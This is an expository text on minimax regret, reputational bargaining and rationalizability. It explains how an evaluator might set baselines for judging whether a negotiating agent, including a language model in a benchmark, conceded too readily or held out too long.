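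Savage also explains why the rule should use regret instead of payoff. In his example, someone owns a ladder that may be defective. A new ladder costs 1, while using the old one gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. A person who cares only about the worst payoff will throw the old ladder away even after tests suggest that it is sound, which Savage considered absurd. For the same reason, a buyer who looks only at the worst payoff over the seller's types will accept 80 from every seller. Regret also counts the bargains that such a buyer misses.

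### Deriving a bid in a sealed-bid negotiation

In Chatterjee and Samuelson's negotiation, the parties submit sealed offers and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's. Linhart and Radner (1989), in *Minimax-regret strategies for bargaining over several variables*, studied players who bid in such negotiations to minimise their largest possible regret in hindsight. The derivation below follows the proof in *Revenue Maximization via Sequential Bilateral Negotiations* (Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu, Kachani and Maglaras, 2013).

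A buyer with value *v* bids *b*, and the seller asks for *s*. Suppose first that the buyer knows only that *s* is at least 0.

1. If *s* is at most *b*, they trade at (*b* + *s*)/2. With hindsight, the buyer would have bid exactly *s* and paid *s*. The regret is (*b* − *s*)/2, which is largest when *s* = 0, where it equals *b*/2.
2. If *s* lies between *b* and *v*, they miss a profitable trade. The buyer could have bid *s* and gained *v* − *s*. This regret approaches *v* − *b* when the seller asks for only slightly more than the buyer bid.
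3. If *s* is above *v*, the buyer could not have gained from any trade, so there is no regret.

The largest regret is therefore the greater of *b*/2 and *v* − *b*. A higher bid raises the first and lowers the second, so the best bid makes them equal:

*b*/2 = *v* − *b*, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 and a largest regret of *v*/3.

A buyer with a value of 0.6 would bid 0.4 and could never regret more than 0.2.

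If a buyer knows that no seller will ask for less than 1/4, the maximum regret from overbidding is smaller. The equation becomes (*b* − 1/4)/2 = *v* − *b*, so the bid is 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the largest regret is (*v* − 1/4)/3.

The figure of 1/4 is the lowest ask if sellers use the same rule as buyers. By the same argument, a seller with value *c* should ask for (2*c* + highest buyer bid)/3. When both sides' values can be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest ask is (highest bid)/3 and the highest bid is (2 + lowest ask)/3. Solving these gives a lowest ask of 1/4 and a highest bid of 3/4. The seller's formula is then 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and the buyer's and seller's formulas both match the equilibrium Chatterjee and Samuelson found for uniformly distributed values.

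In the earlier example of a missed trade, the buyer with a value of 0.5 would have gained 0.05 by bidding the seller's asking price of 0.45. The buyer's regret was therefore 0.05, which is less than the largest regret the buyer risked, 0.083.

An evaluator can score a bid against this baseline. If the buyer's value is 0.7 and the lowest ask is 1/4, the baseline bid is 0.55, with a largest regret of 0.15. Bidding 0.1 more raises the largest regret to 0.20, and bidding 0.1 less raises it to 0.25. Bidding too low is riskier here because a missed trade loses the whole gain, while overbidding raises the price by only half the excess.

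### The uniform prior behind the rule

Linhart and Radner also covered bargaining over both price and quantity. In each case they found a regret-minimising strategy that is linear in the player's true value or cost. They describe its maximum regret as not "unacceptably" large.

Linhart (2001), in *Bargaining solutions with non-standard objectives*, gives three reasons for departing from expected profit in the sealed-bid game. The usual theory requires the players to share common priors, it has infinitely many equilibria with no way for the players to coordinate on one, and it is uncertain how these equilibria relate to behaviour in experiments. Minimax regret leads to a unique solution, which reduces to the linear equilibrium when the two sides' values have the same range. A unique solution also helps an evaluator, who would otherwise have infinitely many baselines to choose from.

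When each side knows only the range of the other's values, regret-minimising bidders act as if those values were uniformly distributed over that range. Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu and colleagues prove this for any split of the difference between the two offers, even when one side's offer alone sets the price.

Minimax regret still involves an implicit prior. An evaluator who chooses the range of possible values and applies the rule gets the same bids as one who assumes a uniform prior and computes the linear equilibrium. If the true distribution is far from uniform, these bids can be poor. Ayvaz-Cavdaroglu and colleagues simulated a property developer deciding which bids to accept from a stream of buyers for a stock of flats. A developer who assumed uniform values earned at least 87% of the full-information revenue when the true values followed a normal distribution, but as little as 33% when they followed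 a skewed Gumbel distribution.

### Hindsight regret ignores the seller's insistence

A more serious problem with the coin toss in the seller example is that hindsight regret depends on what each action would give against each possible type, not on how likely the types are. At a bluff rate of 0.5, no number of insistences rules out a flexible seller, so the largest regret stays at 20 both for accepting and for offering 60. The baseline is therefore still an even coin toss after 20 insistences.

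This contradicts the robust verdicts, which were to hold before the first insistence and concede after the fourth. Using hindsight regret amounts to allowing every prior from 0 to 1, including certainty that the seller is firm and certainty that the seller is flexible, neither of which evidence can change.

Savage also describes a version that uses a narrower set of priors, which he calls the group minimax rule. He imagines a group, such as a jury, whose members value outcomes the same way but disagree about probabilities. Each member calculates the loss from each action under their own probabilities, and the group chooses the action whose largest loss is smallest. In his main application, the group is partly fictitious. An investigator includes a wide range of reasonable opinions and excludes those that colleagues would consider absurd, much as an evaluator does when choosing a prior set.

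After two insistences, with posteriors from 0.31 to 0.73, conceding loses at most 7.7 and holding loses at most 9.1, as calculated earlier. If the buyer concedes with probability *x*, the largest loss is the greater of 7.7*x* and 9.1(1 − *x*). These are equal at *x* = 13/24, or about 0.54, where the largest loss is 4.2.

Under minimax regret, a buyer who can't randomise should concede, because the maximum regret is 7.7 from conceding and 9.1 from not conceding. If the buyer can randomise, they should concede slightly more than half of the time.

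### Using the evidence in a plan

Savage shows that even hindsight regret can take account of evidence if the person applies the rule to a complete plan before observing anything. Suppose the buyer decides before the talks how likely it will be to concede if the seller insists twice. A firm seller always insists twice, so holding costs 20. A flexible seller does so only a quarter of the time, so conceding costs an average of 20 × 1/4 = 5 across all flexible sellers. The buyer minimises its largest regret by planning to concede with probability 4/5, which reduces that regret to 4.

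The table shows the probability of conceding under each version of the rule. In the plan column, the buyer decides in advance what to do after that number of insistences. The last column uses the range of priors from 0.1 to 0.4.

| Insistences | Hindsight regret, on the spot | Hindsight regret, planned in advance | Loss over the posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
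| 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1 |

Only the last column agrees with the robust verdicts, with probability 1 of holding at the start and probability 1 of conceding after four insistences. The plan responds to evidence, but it still randomizes between holding and conceding before the first insistence because it allows for every prior.

Planning also changes the answer when the buyer uses the prior set. The probability of two insistences is 0.55 under a prior of 0.4 but only 0.325 under a prior of 0.1. Before the talks, the loss from holding after two insistences is therefore at most 9.1 × 0.55 = 5.0, and the loss from conceding is at most 7.7 × 0.325 = 2.5. To minimise the larger of the two losses, the buyer concedes with probability 2/3, instead of the 13/24 it would choose after hearing the seller insist.

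Savage illustrates this conflict with Peter and Paul, who must jointly bet on whether a majority voted for or against a proposal. Peter is certain that 55% voted for it, and Paul is certain that 55% voted against. Before they see a random sample of 1,001 ballots, both are happy to bet on whichever side has the majority in the sample, since each thinks there is only about a 0.0008 probability that this will be the wrong side. Once they have seen the ballots, one of them will dismiss the result as a fluke and want to break the agreement. Savage considers this a serious objection when the members of the group never made such an agreement.

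The same objection applies to an agent that never committed to a plan. An evaluator who scores a single decision should therefore use the loss over the posteriors, because the agent made that decision knowing the seller had insisted. The planned version suits tasks such as judging a written negotiation policy before anyone has used it.

### Scoring one action against a mixed baseline

A transcript shows that the buyer accepted or that it didn't. It can't show that the buyer accepted with probability 0.54.

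Subtracting the baseline's 4.2 from the largest loss of the action taken gives a poor score, because it penalises an agent that follows the baseline perfectly. The penalty is 3.5 for conceding and 4.9 for holding. An agent following the baseline would concede 13 times in 24 and hold the other 11 times, so its average penalty would be 4.2.

A better test is whether the baseline ever takes the observed action. After the seller has insisted twice, the baseline sometimes concedes and sometimes holds, so the evaluator should not record conceding as capitulation or holding as rigidity. Before the seller first insists, the baseline never concedes, so a buyer who accepts 80 at that point has departed from it, with a loss of between 4 and 16 depending on the prior.

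The hedged offer from the discussion of imprecise probability also departs from the mixed baseline, which never includes it. The hedged offer's largest loss after two insistences is 6.0.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the evaluator can replay the same two insistences 100 times and compare the number of concessions with the baseline's. An agent following the baseline would usually concede between about 44 and 64 times. An agent that conceded 90 times would have a largest average loss of 0.9 × 7.7 = 6.9, compared with 4.2 for the baseline.

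Savage requires only that the agent's choice depend on something irrelevant to the merits of the options, so the agent doesn't need to toss a coin. A buyer who concedes on even dates and holds on odd ones would meet this condition if firm sellers were equally common on both. But if the buyer's habit is related to the seller's type, the evaluator has to check which sellers the buyer conceded to, not just how often.

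For a single transcript, the evaluator can still report the largest loss the action risked, next to the baseline's 4.2. This describes the agent's exposure to error without calling the concession a mistake.

### An unused option can change the baseline

The statistician Herman Chernoff objected that adding an option can change which of the original options the minimax-regret rule selects, even if the new option isn't chosen. Savage compares this to a customer who tells the butcher that, since there are geese, he will have a duck instead of a chicken.

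The seller example can reproduce the problem. Suppose a broker will put the offer of 60 to the seller on the buyer's behalf. If the seller is flexible, the broker obtains extras worth 10, for a total surplus of 50. If the seller is firm, the attempt fails and costs the buyer 12. After two insistences, the values and largest losses are:

| Option | Value at posterior 0.31 | Value at posterior 0.73 | Largest loss without the broker | Largest loss with the broker |
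|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 80 | 20 | 20 | 7.7 | 10.9 |
| Offer 60 directly | 27.7 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| Use the broker | 30.9 | 4.9 | – | 15.1 |

A buyer who can't randomise should accept when there is no broker and offer 60 when there is one, although using the broker is the riskiest choice. If the buyer can randomise, adding the broker lowers the probability of conceding from 0.54 to 0.35, even though the baseline still never uses the broker. The broker matters because it raises the standard for judging the other options. With the broker available, accepting at a posterior of 0.31 falls short of 30.9 instead of 27.7.

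Under a single prior this can't happen. If accepting has a higher expected value than offering 60, it still does after the broker appears.

Savage conceded that the rule therefore can't be said to select the best action. He valued it as a rule of thumb for cases where people can't say what is best, and he noted that a group may sensibly behave this way. A banquet committee about to agree on chicken might settle on duck as a compromise after learning that goose is available. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and uses this dependence on the available options to identify ambiguity, or uncertainty that a person doesn't express as a single set of probabilities.

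These replies make the behaviour understandable, but a score still shouldn't change because an evaluator remembered an option the agent could not have used. The evaluator should fix the menu along with the prior set, and include only moves that were available to the agent. This is easier in a simulated negotiation with a list of permitted moves than in a free conversation, where somebody can nearly always think of another offer.

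The minimax-regret baseline also depends on whether the buyer can randomise. If the buyer must choose one of accepting, offering 60 and making the hedged offer, the hedged offer has the smallest maximum regret, at 6.0. Yet it is not the best choice under any posterior. Without randomisation, minimax regret, like maximin, can therefore require an action that is a certain mistake under E-admissibility. An evaluator who uses minimax regret should allow randomised baselines or remove such actions first.

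### Dependence on the extreme priors

The baseline for two insistences depends only on the two ends of the prior range. If the lower end moves from 0.1 to 0.05, the largest loss from conceding rises from 7.7 to 13.0, and the probability of conceding falls from 0.54 to 0.41. The result is the same whether one expert in a hundred accepts the lower figure or 99 do. Savage called the group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" for this reason.

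He also pointed out that members of a real group could misstate their probabilities to sway the decision in their favor. An evaluator who collects ranges from experienced buyers faces the same risk, especially if some of those buyers sell or develop the agents being evaluated.

Giving less weight to rare opinions is the usual remedy, but it brings back the weights that minimax regret was meant to avoid. A better reply is that the evaluator should already have defended both ends of the range with evidence. Minimax regret also responds more gradually than maximin, because it considers both possible errors and shifts in proportion to their size.

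The sensitivity is most harmful when the evaluator uses hindsight regret, because the extremes are then certainty in each direction. Savage's example is an even-money bet that the internal combustion engines in American cars would be obsolete by 1970. In 1954, he expected any reader to regard a bet against obsolescence as a sound investment, but under minimax regret the best choice was to pick a side by tossing a coin.

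### Is it irrational to depart from the baseline?

A buyer with a prior of 0.3 should concede every time after two insistences. Under the minimax-regret baseline, this buyer would hold in 11 cases out of 24, which would lower its expected surplus. Savage notes that, for someone with definite probabilities, a mixture of actions can never be better than the best action in it, since an average can't exceed the largest value in it. A buyer who departs from the mixed baseline may therefore be acting correctly on a reasonable prior.

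Savage's defence of minimax regret is limited. He imagines someone who follows the rule and an adviser who, from long experience, recommends a different action. The person can answer that their own choice can't lose more than a certain small amount, while the adviser's could lose much more. They might say this even if their own probabilities favoured the adviser's choice, because they don't trust those probabilities enough to act on them.

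This answer is convincing only when the maximum loss it guarantees is small. After three insistences, the baseline concedes with probability 0.92 and risks a loss of at most 1.1, while holding risks 13.7, so a buyer who holds there takes a much larger risk than necessary. After two insistences, randomising reduces the largest loss only from 7.7 to 4.2, so a buyer with any confidence in its prior has little reason to randomise.

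By the second edition, Savage no longer defended even this much. His preface lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" statistical devices of his day. An evaluator can still use the baseline as a reference point for comparing agents, as long as the score doesn't count every departure from it as an error.

### When both sides minimise regret

The calculations for the seller example treat the counterpart's behaviour as fixed. But in the sealed-bid case, the seller's lowest ask depends on what buyers bid, and the buyers' bids depend on what sellers ask. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (Hyafil and Boutilier, 2012) defines an equilibrium for such situations. Each party knows which types the others might be and what each type would do, but has no probabilities for the types. A *minimax-regret equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every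 party's strategy minimises that party's largest regret over the others' possible types, given the others' strategies.

Hyafil and Boutilier prove that such an equilibrium exists whenever the numbers of parties, actions and types are finite and the parties can randomise. Without randomisation, there may be none. For a negotiation between two strategic agents, the equilibrium gives an evaluator a baseline that requires no prior over types. But the agents still need to know how each type behaves, which is the information the bluff rate provides in the seller example.

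Negotiation between regret-minimising parties may also be hard to make efficient. In *Minimax Regret and Efficient Bargaining Under Uncertainty*, Peters and Bossert (2001) studied which rules for dividing the gains are efficient for bargainers who minimise regret and don't yet know the state of the world. They identified a class of such rules for two bargainers, but found that with three or more, only dictatorial rules qualified unless the measure of regret adjusted to the scale of each party's payoffs.

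Halpern and Pass don't assume that either player knows the other's strategy. Each player first considers everything the other might do and discards those of its own strategies that don't minimise its largest regret. It then assumes the other has done the same and repeats the calculation with the remaining strategies.

Minimax regret has been applied to a game in which two players each demand a whole number from 0 to 100. If the demands add up to 100 or less, both players get what they asked for; otherwise both get nothing. Any pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, so we can't tell from equilibrium alone whether a demand of 30 is a capitulation.

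A player who demands *x* could regret asking for too little by up to 100 − *x*, if the other demands nothing. The player could regret asking for too much by up to *x* − 1, if the other demands 101 − *x*, since a demand one lower would have succeeded. Demands of 50 and 51 have the smallest maximum regret, 50. In the second round, a player who expects the other to demand 50 or 51 has no regret from demanding 50 but could regret demanding 51 by 50, so only 50 remains. The rule leads to an equal split without assuming anything about fairness.

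In some games, iterated regret minimisation describes people's behaviour better than equilibrium does. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two travellers each claim compensation of between $2 and $100. If the claims differ, the lower claimant receives the lower amount plus $2, and the higher claimant receives the lower amount minus $2. In the only equilibrium, both claim $2, whereas iterated regret minimisation selects $97. When Becker, Carter and Naeve invited members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 33 of the 45 who named a single amount chose $95 or more. Against all the entries, a claim of $97 earned the most, averaging $85.09, and a claim of $2 earned the least, averaging $3.92.

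The regret-minimising claim of $97 is not the best reply to itself, because a traveller who knew that the other would claim $97 should claim $96. Halpern and Pass accept this because their players don't know what the others will do. But a negotiator with good information about the counterpart may be right to depart from the regret-minimising strategy. Halpern and Pass also construct a game in which their procedure gives each player a payoff of 2, although the players could have coordinated on an outcome worth more than 1,000,000 to each.

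The result depends on which strategies the players consider at the start. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains from defecting in any one round but both do better if both cooperate, the procedure leads both players to defect throughout. This is because the calculation fully counts even a very strange opponent who starts by defecting and then cooperates as long as the other player defects. Halpern and Pass show that the players can cooperate if they begin with a smaller and more plausible set of strategies. An evaluator who applies their method to a negotiation therefore has to defend the set of counterpart strategies, just as one who uses loss has to defend the set of priors.

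## Baselines against a counterpart who also reasons about the agent

The flexible seller in the running example insists half the time, whatever it thinks of the buyer. A more calculating seller would always insist until the final offer, because giving way means selling at 60 for no profit, while insisting might bring 80. The buyer could then not treat the seller's insistence as evidence of firmness.

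The posterior now stays equal to the prior, so for every prior from 0.1 to 0.4, accepting 80 is a capitulation and holding after four insistences is no longer rigidity.

How long a seller insists on a price of 80 also depends on what it believes about the buyer, since insisting gains nothing if the buyer will never pay that much. Both the agent's prior about the counterpart and the counterpart's prior about the agent therefore matter.

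### When to give in

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) analyses a negotiation in which either side may be stubborn. A stubborn negotiator, like the firm seller, always demands the same share and never accepts less. A rational negotiator can imitate a stubborn one, so each side waits for the other to give in, even though delay makes a deal worth less.

The running example needs different prices here, because a flexible seller must gain something by giving in. The buyer still values the item at 100 and a rational seller's limit is still 60, so there is a surplus of 40 to divide. The seller demands 84 and the buyer offers 76. Each would gain 24, or 0.6 of the surplus, if the other gave in, and 16 by giving in. Both have a discount rate of 0.1, so a payoff loses about 10% of its value per unit of time.

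Consider a buyer who could give in now but waits a little longer. Waiting costs 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 per unit of time. If the seller gives in meanwhile, the buyer gets 24 instead of 16, a gain of 8. The buyer is indifferent if the seller gives in at a rate λ such that

8 × λ = 1.6, which gives λ = 0.2.

At this rate, the chance that the seller gives in during a very short interval is 0.2 times the length of the interval. The same calculation for the seller gives the buyer's rate. If side *i* demands a share α*ᵢ*, side *j* demands α*ⱼ*, and *j* has the discount rate *rⱼ*, Abreu and Gul's general formula for *i*'s rate is

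λ*ᵢ* = *rⱼ*(1 − α*ᵢ*) ÷ (α*ᵢ* + α*ⱼ* − 1).

With these numbers, it gives 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2.

Each side's concession rate depends only on the two demands and the other side's impatience, not on either prior, because its concessions have to keep the other side indifferent. If both sides demanded 0.8 of the surplus, the rate would fall to 0.033 and the standoff would last much longer.

### Where the priors enter

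Only rational negotiators give in, so concessions at a constant rate must eventually stop. Suppose a side is stubborn with probability *z* and does not give in at the very start. The probability that it is still holding out at time *t* is e^(−0.2*t*). This falls to *z*, leaving only the stubborn type, at time −ln(*z*) ÷ 0.2, which is 11.5 if *z* is 0.1 and 23 if *z* is 0.01.

In equilibrium, both sides must reach this point at the same time. If the buyer reached it first, a rational seller would know the buyer was stubborn and would give in at once. But a rational buyer would foresee this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, which contradicts the constant rate of giving in.

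The side that would take longer therefore has to give in at the very start with some probability. If it doesn't, the other side becomes more convinced that it is stubborn, and the two then run out of doubt at the same moment. Abreu and Gul prove that this equilibrium is unique when each side has one possible stubborn type. When the two rates are equal, the weaker side's chance of giving in at once is

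1 − (probability that it is stubborn ÷ probability that the other side is stubborn).

In the table, the agent is the buyer, and the seller is stubborn with probability 0.1. The last two columns give the expected surplus of a rational buyer and a rational seller.

| Seller's prior that the buyer is stubborn | Chance that the buyer gives in at once | Same chance for a rational buyer | Buyer's surplus | Seller's surplus |
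|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 16 | 23.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |

The seller's type and the buyer's prior about it are the same in every row, but the seller's opinion of the buyer changes. That change moves the buyer's concession baseline from almost always giving in at once to never giving in at once. A prior set that covers only the counterpart's type would miss this effect.

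In the last row, the two sides together expect 32 of the available 40. Almost all of the other 8 is lost to delay, because the sides fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which has a probability of 0.01.

The ratio of the priors is enough to determine who gives in at once only when the two sides' concession rates are equal. If the buyer demands 0.6 of the surplus and the seller only 0.55, the buyer is the weaker side even with equal priors. It then gives in at once with probability 0.23 if both priors are 0.1, and 0.40 if both are 0.01.

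### The bluff rate depends on the prior

The rate of 0.2 is an average over stubborn and rational negotiators. Since the stubborn ones never give in, the rational ones must give in at a higher rate, which rises as fewer of them remain. The correct baseline for scoring a rational agent is therefore the rational type's own behaviour rather than this average.

It also determines the bluff rate, which had to be assumed in earlier sections. If both priors are 0.1, a rational seller who is still holding will hold for one more unit of time with probability 0.80 at the start, 0.75 at time 5 and 0.31 at time 10. If both are 0.01, the probability is still 0.80 at time 10.

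If the counterpart plays this equilibrium, the evaluator should therefore vary the two priors and calculate the bluff rate from them. Sweeping the prior and the bluff rate separately would include many combinations that could not occur. The separate sweep remains correct for a counterpart with fixed rules, such as the program in TERMS-Bench. Liang and Xu's tests, in which language models play both sides, are closer to the situation Abreu and Gul describe.

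### Scoring an agent that is indifferent

Suppose the buyer gives in at time 3. The seller has been giving in at a rate that makes the expected gain from waiting equal to the loss from delay, so the buyer expects a payoff of 16 whether it plans to give in at time 3, 8 or 11. Giving in at time 3 therefore loses nothing in expectation, so the evaluator can't call it capitulation, and can't call holding out at time 3 rigidity either.

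The very start is an exception. If the buyer is the stronger side, the seller may be about to give in, so the buyer should wait a moment to find out. Suppose the buyer is stubborn with probability 0.1 and the seller with probability 0.01. The seller then gives in at once with probability 0.9, so waiting is worth 23.2 to the buyer. Abreu and Gul assume that the two sides split the surplus equally if both give in together, so giving in at once is worth 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 16 = 19.6, which is 3.6 less than waiting. If the priors are reversed, the buyer is the weaker side and loses nothing by giving in at once.

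Holding on after all doubt has gone is also an error. A rational seller would have given in by then, so the buyer faces a stubborn one and can only lose by waiting. Waiting five more units of time reduces the value of giving in from 16 to 9.7. The larger of the two priors determines when doubt ends (the rates being equal), so the time is 11.5 if either prior is 0.1 and 23 only if both are 0.01. With both priors anywhere from 0.01 to 0.1, the verdicts are:

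| Buyer's behaviour | Verdict over the whole range |
|---|---|
| Gives in at once | depends on which side is likelier to be stubborn |
| Gives in after the start but before 11.5 | no error |
| Still holding between 11.5 and 23 | depends on the priors |
| Still holding after 23 | rigidity |

An evaluator can learn more from how often a buyer concedes over many episodes than from a single concession. Suppose the evaluator runs 100 negotiations against a seller programmed never to give in, without telling the buyer. If the prior probability that the seller is stubborn is 0.1, a buyer following the equilibrium would give in at once about 91, 53 or 0 times, depending on the row of the first table, and these counts are easy to tell apart. The overall level of the priors is much harder to detect. By time 5, the buyer would have given in about 70 times if both priors were 0.1 and about 64 times if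 both were 0.01, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The frequency test is also weak, because any rate of immediate concession from 0 to 0.91 fits the equilibrium for some pair of priors in the range. Only a buyer who concedes immediately more than 91% of the time departs from the equilibrium under every pair. When the buyer is the weaker side, even that buyer averages 16, exactly what it would get in equilibrium.

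The agent randomises at the rate that keeps the counterpart willing to give in, not to limit its own loss as in the minimax-regret baseline. As long as the counterpart doesn't react, no other rate would earn the agent less. Giving in too often lowers the agent's surplus only when counterparts learn about it. For example, if sellers who are stubborn with probability 0.01 lower their estimate that the buyer is stubborn from 0.1 to 0.01, the buyer's expected surplus drops from 23.2 to 16. An evaluator should therefore report unusual frequencies of giving in as a departure from equilibrium, and call them a loss only if future counterparts are likely to notice.

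### Limits of the equilibrium baseline

The baseline treats every concession as a full concession. A buyer that raises its offer from 76 to 78 has shown that it isn't stubborn, so a seller that might still be stubborn can wait for the full 84. Abreu and Gul show that when offers are frequent, revealing one's rationality amounts to accepting the other side's demand. They consider this a strength of the model, since the result doesn't depend on who makes offers when. But the baseline therefore contains no gradual concessions, although most transcripts show them.

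The result also depends on how stubborn the stubborn types are. Abreu and Gul report a referee's example of a type that demands a certain share but would accept 80% of it. A rational opponent might then offer that 80% first, and the details of the bargaining procedure could matter again.

The baseline also depends on what stubborn types are assumed to demand. Abreu and Gul find that, with a rich enough set of types and equally patient players, each side gets about half the surplus as the probability of stubbornness approaches zero. In *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser 2020), stubborn players choose their opening demand and then stick to it. As a result, a rational player can get any share up to one half in symmetric equilibria. A player can do well with an unattractive demand if opponents think it likely to come from a stubborn player, and may avoid a better one for fear of looking rational.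 Sanktjohanser concludes that assuming any particular stubborn type "is not innocuous". An evaluator's set of priors therefore has to cover what stubborn negotiators demand as well as how common they are.

The formula also requires that delay reduce payoffs by a known amount. In TERMS-Bench, payoffs don't shrink with time, so the discount rate is zero and the formula gives a concession rate of zero. An evaluator would need a different model there.

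Finally, the equilibrium requires both sides to know both priors. Suppose each side thinks it is more likely than the other to seem stubborn. Each then expects the other to give in at the start, and neither does. Both may be reasoning correctly from their own beliefs, although they would not both wait for this reason in any equilibrium with shared priors.

### What an agent can guarantee

Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, drops the assumption of shared priors. He points out that stubborn types often stand for things a player or an outside observer can't be sure about, so it is odd to assume that everyone knows exactly how common they are. He asks how much a negotiator can secure if it knows only that the counterpart is rational and sees at least some minimum chance that the negotiator is committed.

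The negotiator first announces a *posture*, a schedule of demands for the whole negotiation. With probability *k*, it becomes committed to that schedule and can't depart from it. The counterpart may believe anything else about the negotiator, provided that it gives the announced schedule a probability of at least *k* and responds optimally to its beliefs. The largest share that the negotiator can guarantee is

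1 ÷ (1 − ln *k*).

This is 30% if the probability of commitment is 1 in 10, 13% if it is 1 in 1,000 and still 7% if it is 1 in a million.

To secure this share, the negotiator demands it at the start and then raises the demand to compensate for any delay. With a discount rate *r*, the demand at time *t* is e^(*rt*) ÷ (1 − ln *k*), up to the whole surplus. The increase offsets the discounting, so the demand is worth the same whenever the counterpart accepts it.

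The formula follows from considering the belief that would make the counterpart hold out longest:

1. The counterpart thinks that the negotiator is committed with probability *k*, and otherwise will surrender the whole surplus at a rate just high enough to make waiting worthwhile. If it expected a slower surrender, it would accept. If it expected a faster one, it would sooner become convinced of the commitment when no surrender came.
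2. If the opening demand is *u*, the demand at time *t* is *u*e^(*rt*). Accepting later means accepting a worse deal, and the surrender rate that compensates for this and for the delay is *r* ÷ (*u*e^(*rt*)).
3. The demand reaches the whole surplus when e^(*rt*) = 1/*u*. Adding up the surrender rate until then gives 1/*u* − 1.
4. The counterpart is certain of the commitment once the accumulated rate reaches −ln *k*. It then accepts, because later demands will only be higher.
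5. For this to happen before the demand reaches the whole surplus, −ln *k* has to be less than 1/*u* − 1. The negotiator can therefore secure any *u* below 1 ÷ (1 − ln *k*).

A negotiator whose demand stays constant can guarantee much less. With *k* = 0.1, the best constant demand is 25% of the surplus, and it guarantees only 12% once possible delay is counted. A more patient negotiator can guarantee more. Under Wolitzky's formula for unequal discount rates, the guarantee at *k* = 0.1 rises from 30% to 54% if the negotiator's rate is half the counterpart's, and falls to 13% if it is double.

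If the counterpart may also be committed, the negotiator has to multiply its guarantee by the probability that the counterpart isn't, because a committed counterpart might demand everything. When each side's probability of being committed is between 0.01 and 0.1, the guarantee ranges from 16% to 30% of the surplus. Over the same priors, the chance of giving in at once in Abreu and Gul's model varies much more, from 0 to 0.9.

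Mass, in *Strategies under Strategic Uncertainty*, proposes a related rule for games in general. A player first rules out everything that no rational opponent would do, then picks the action with the best worst case. In one of her examples, a player can guarantee a payoff of only 4 if the opponent might do anything, but 5 after ruling out an action that would always be bad for the opponent. Assuming a rational counterpart can therefore raise the standard for the agent, even without a prior.

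### A floor on payoff does not say when to concede

In the example with a surplus of 40, a buyer with *k* = 0.1 could guarantee itself 12.1 against a rational seller who can't commit. It would open by offering 87.9, then lower its offer to about 80 by time 5 and to 60 by time 12. The offers keep getting worse for the seller, so this buyer never concedes in the usual sense. An evaluator who used this schedule as a concession baseline would fault almost every real negotiator.

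The guarantee also doesn't predict what a rational counterpart will do. Wolitzky proves that, for any posture, a negotiator could reasonably expect any payoff from the guaranteed one up to just short of the whole surplus. Surpluses of 12.1 and 35 are both compatible with rational play on both sides.

An evaluator can use the figure to judge a complete strategy. A buyer who ends up with a surplus of 5 against a rational seller could have secured more, provided it was able to announce a schedule of demands and the seller gave that announcement at least a 10% chance of being binding. Many tests don't allow such announcements. The guarantee is also unhelpful once the counterpart has offered more. If the seller is already asking 84, the buyer can secure 16 by accepting.

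### Beliefs about beliefs

The equilibrium baseline depends on what each side thinks the other believes. In game theory, a player's *first-order* beliefs are about the payoffs, its *second-order* beliefs are about the other players' first-order beliefs, and so on without end. A model specifies all of these levels, but an evaluator can observe at most a few.

*A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007) shows that predictions can depend heavily on levels of belief that nobody observes. A strategy is *rationalizable* if it is a best reply to some belief about opponents who are themselves rational, expect others to be rational, and so on. A small change in beliefs can make any rationalizable strategy the only rationalizable one, so only predictions that hold for all rationalizable strategies survive every such change.

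*Robust Predictions in Infinite-Horizon Games* (2012), by Weinstein and Yildiz, extends this result to bargaining. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two players with complete information take turns proposing a division. If each round of delay reduces payoffs by 10%, the standard prediction is immediate agreement, with about 53% for the player who proposes first. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, for any division and any date, there are beliefs arbitrarily close to those in the model under which agreement on that division at that date is the only rationalizable outcome.

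Suppose the target is a fifth-round agreement that gives the seller 90%. Both players plan to demand everything and reject every offer until then, and to accept only the 90–10 split in that round. If each expects the other to follow this plan, neither gains by departing from it. Game theorists usually dismiss such plans because they rely on threats that nobody would carry out.

Now suppose each player has a slight doubt, giving a tiny probability to payoffs that would make the plan the only sensible choice. Otherwise, it believes that the payoffs are as stated and that the other player has a similar doubt, one level further removed. The plan was already a best reply, and the doubt makes it the only best reply. With enough levels, an observer who can measure only the first ten or hundred levels can't distinguish these players from the ones in the original model.

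The evaluator can't use this equilibrium to prove that a buyer capitulated without assuming something about beliefs that no transcript shows. This is true even of a buyer who accepts 10% in the fifth round, which looks like a clear case. Asking the agent how likely the counterpart is to be firm wouldn't help, because the answer covers only the agent's belief about the counterpart, not its belief about what the counterpart believes.

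The usual objection is that nobody holds such beliefs. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that giving up all shared knowledge of the payoffs is in many settings an "unnecessarily demanding robustness test". Weinstein and Yildiz admit that the types they construct are complicated and hard to relate to economic quantities. In an earlier version of the paper, *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability in Infinite-Horizon Games* (2011), they reply that their general theorem needs only finite models in which the players share a common prior. A common prior makes the players' beliefs consistent with one another, but not necessarily plausible.

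The objection seems right for scoring. A chain of doubts designed to justify a particular agreement is not a reasonable belief, so it doesn't belong in the prior set. An evaluator who leaves such beliefs out should state that the verdict assumes both sides understand the payoffs.

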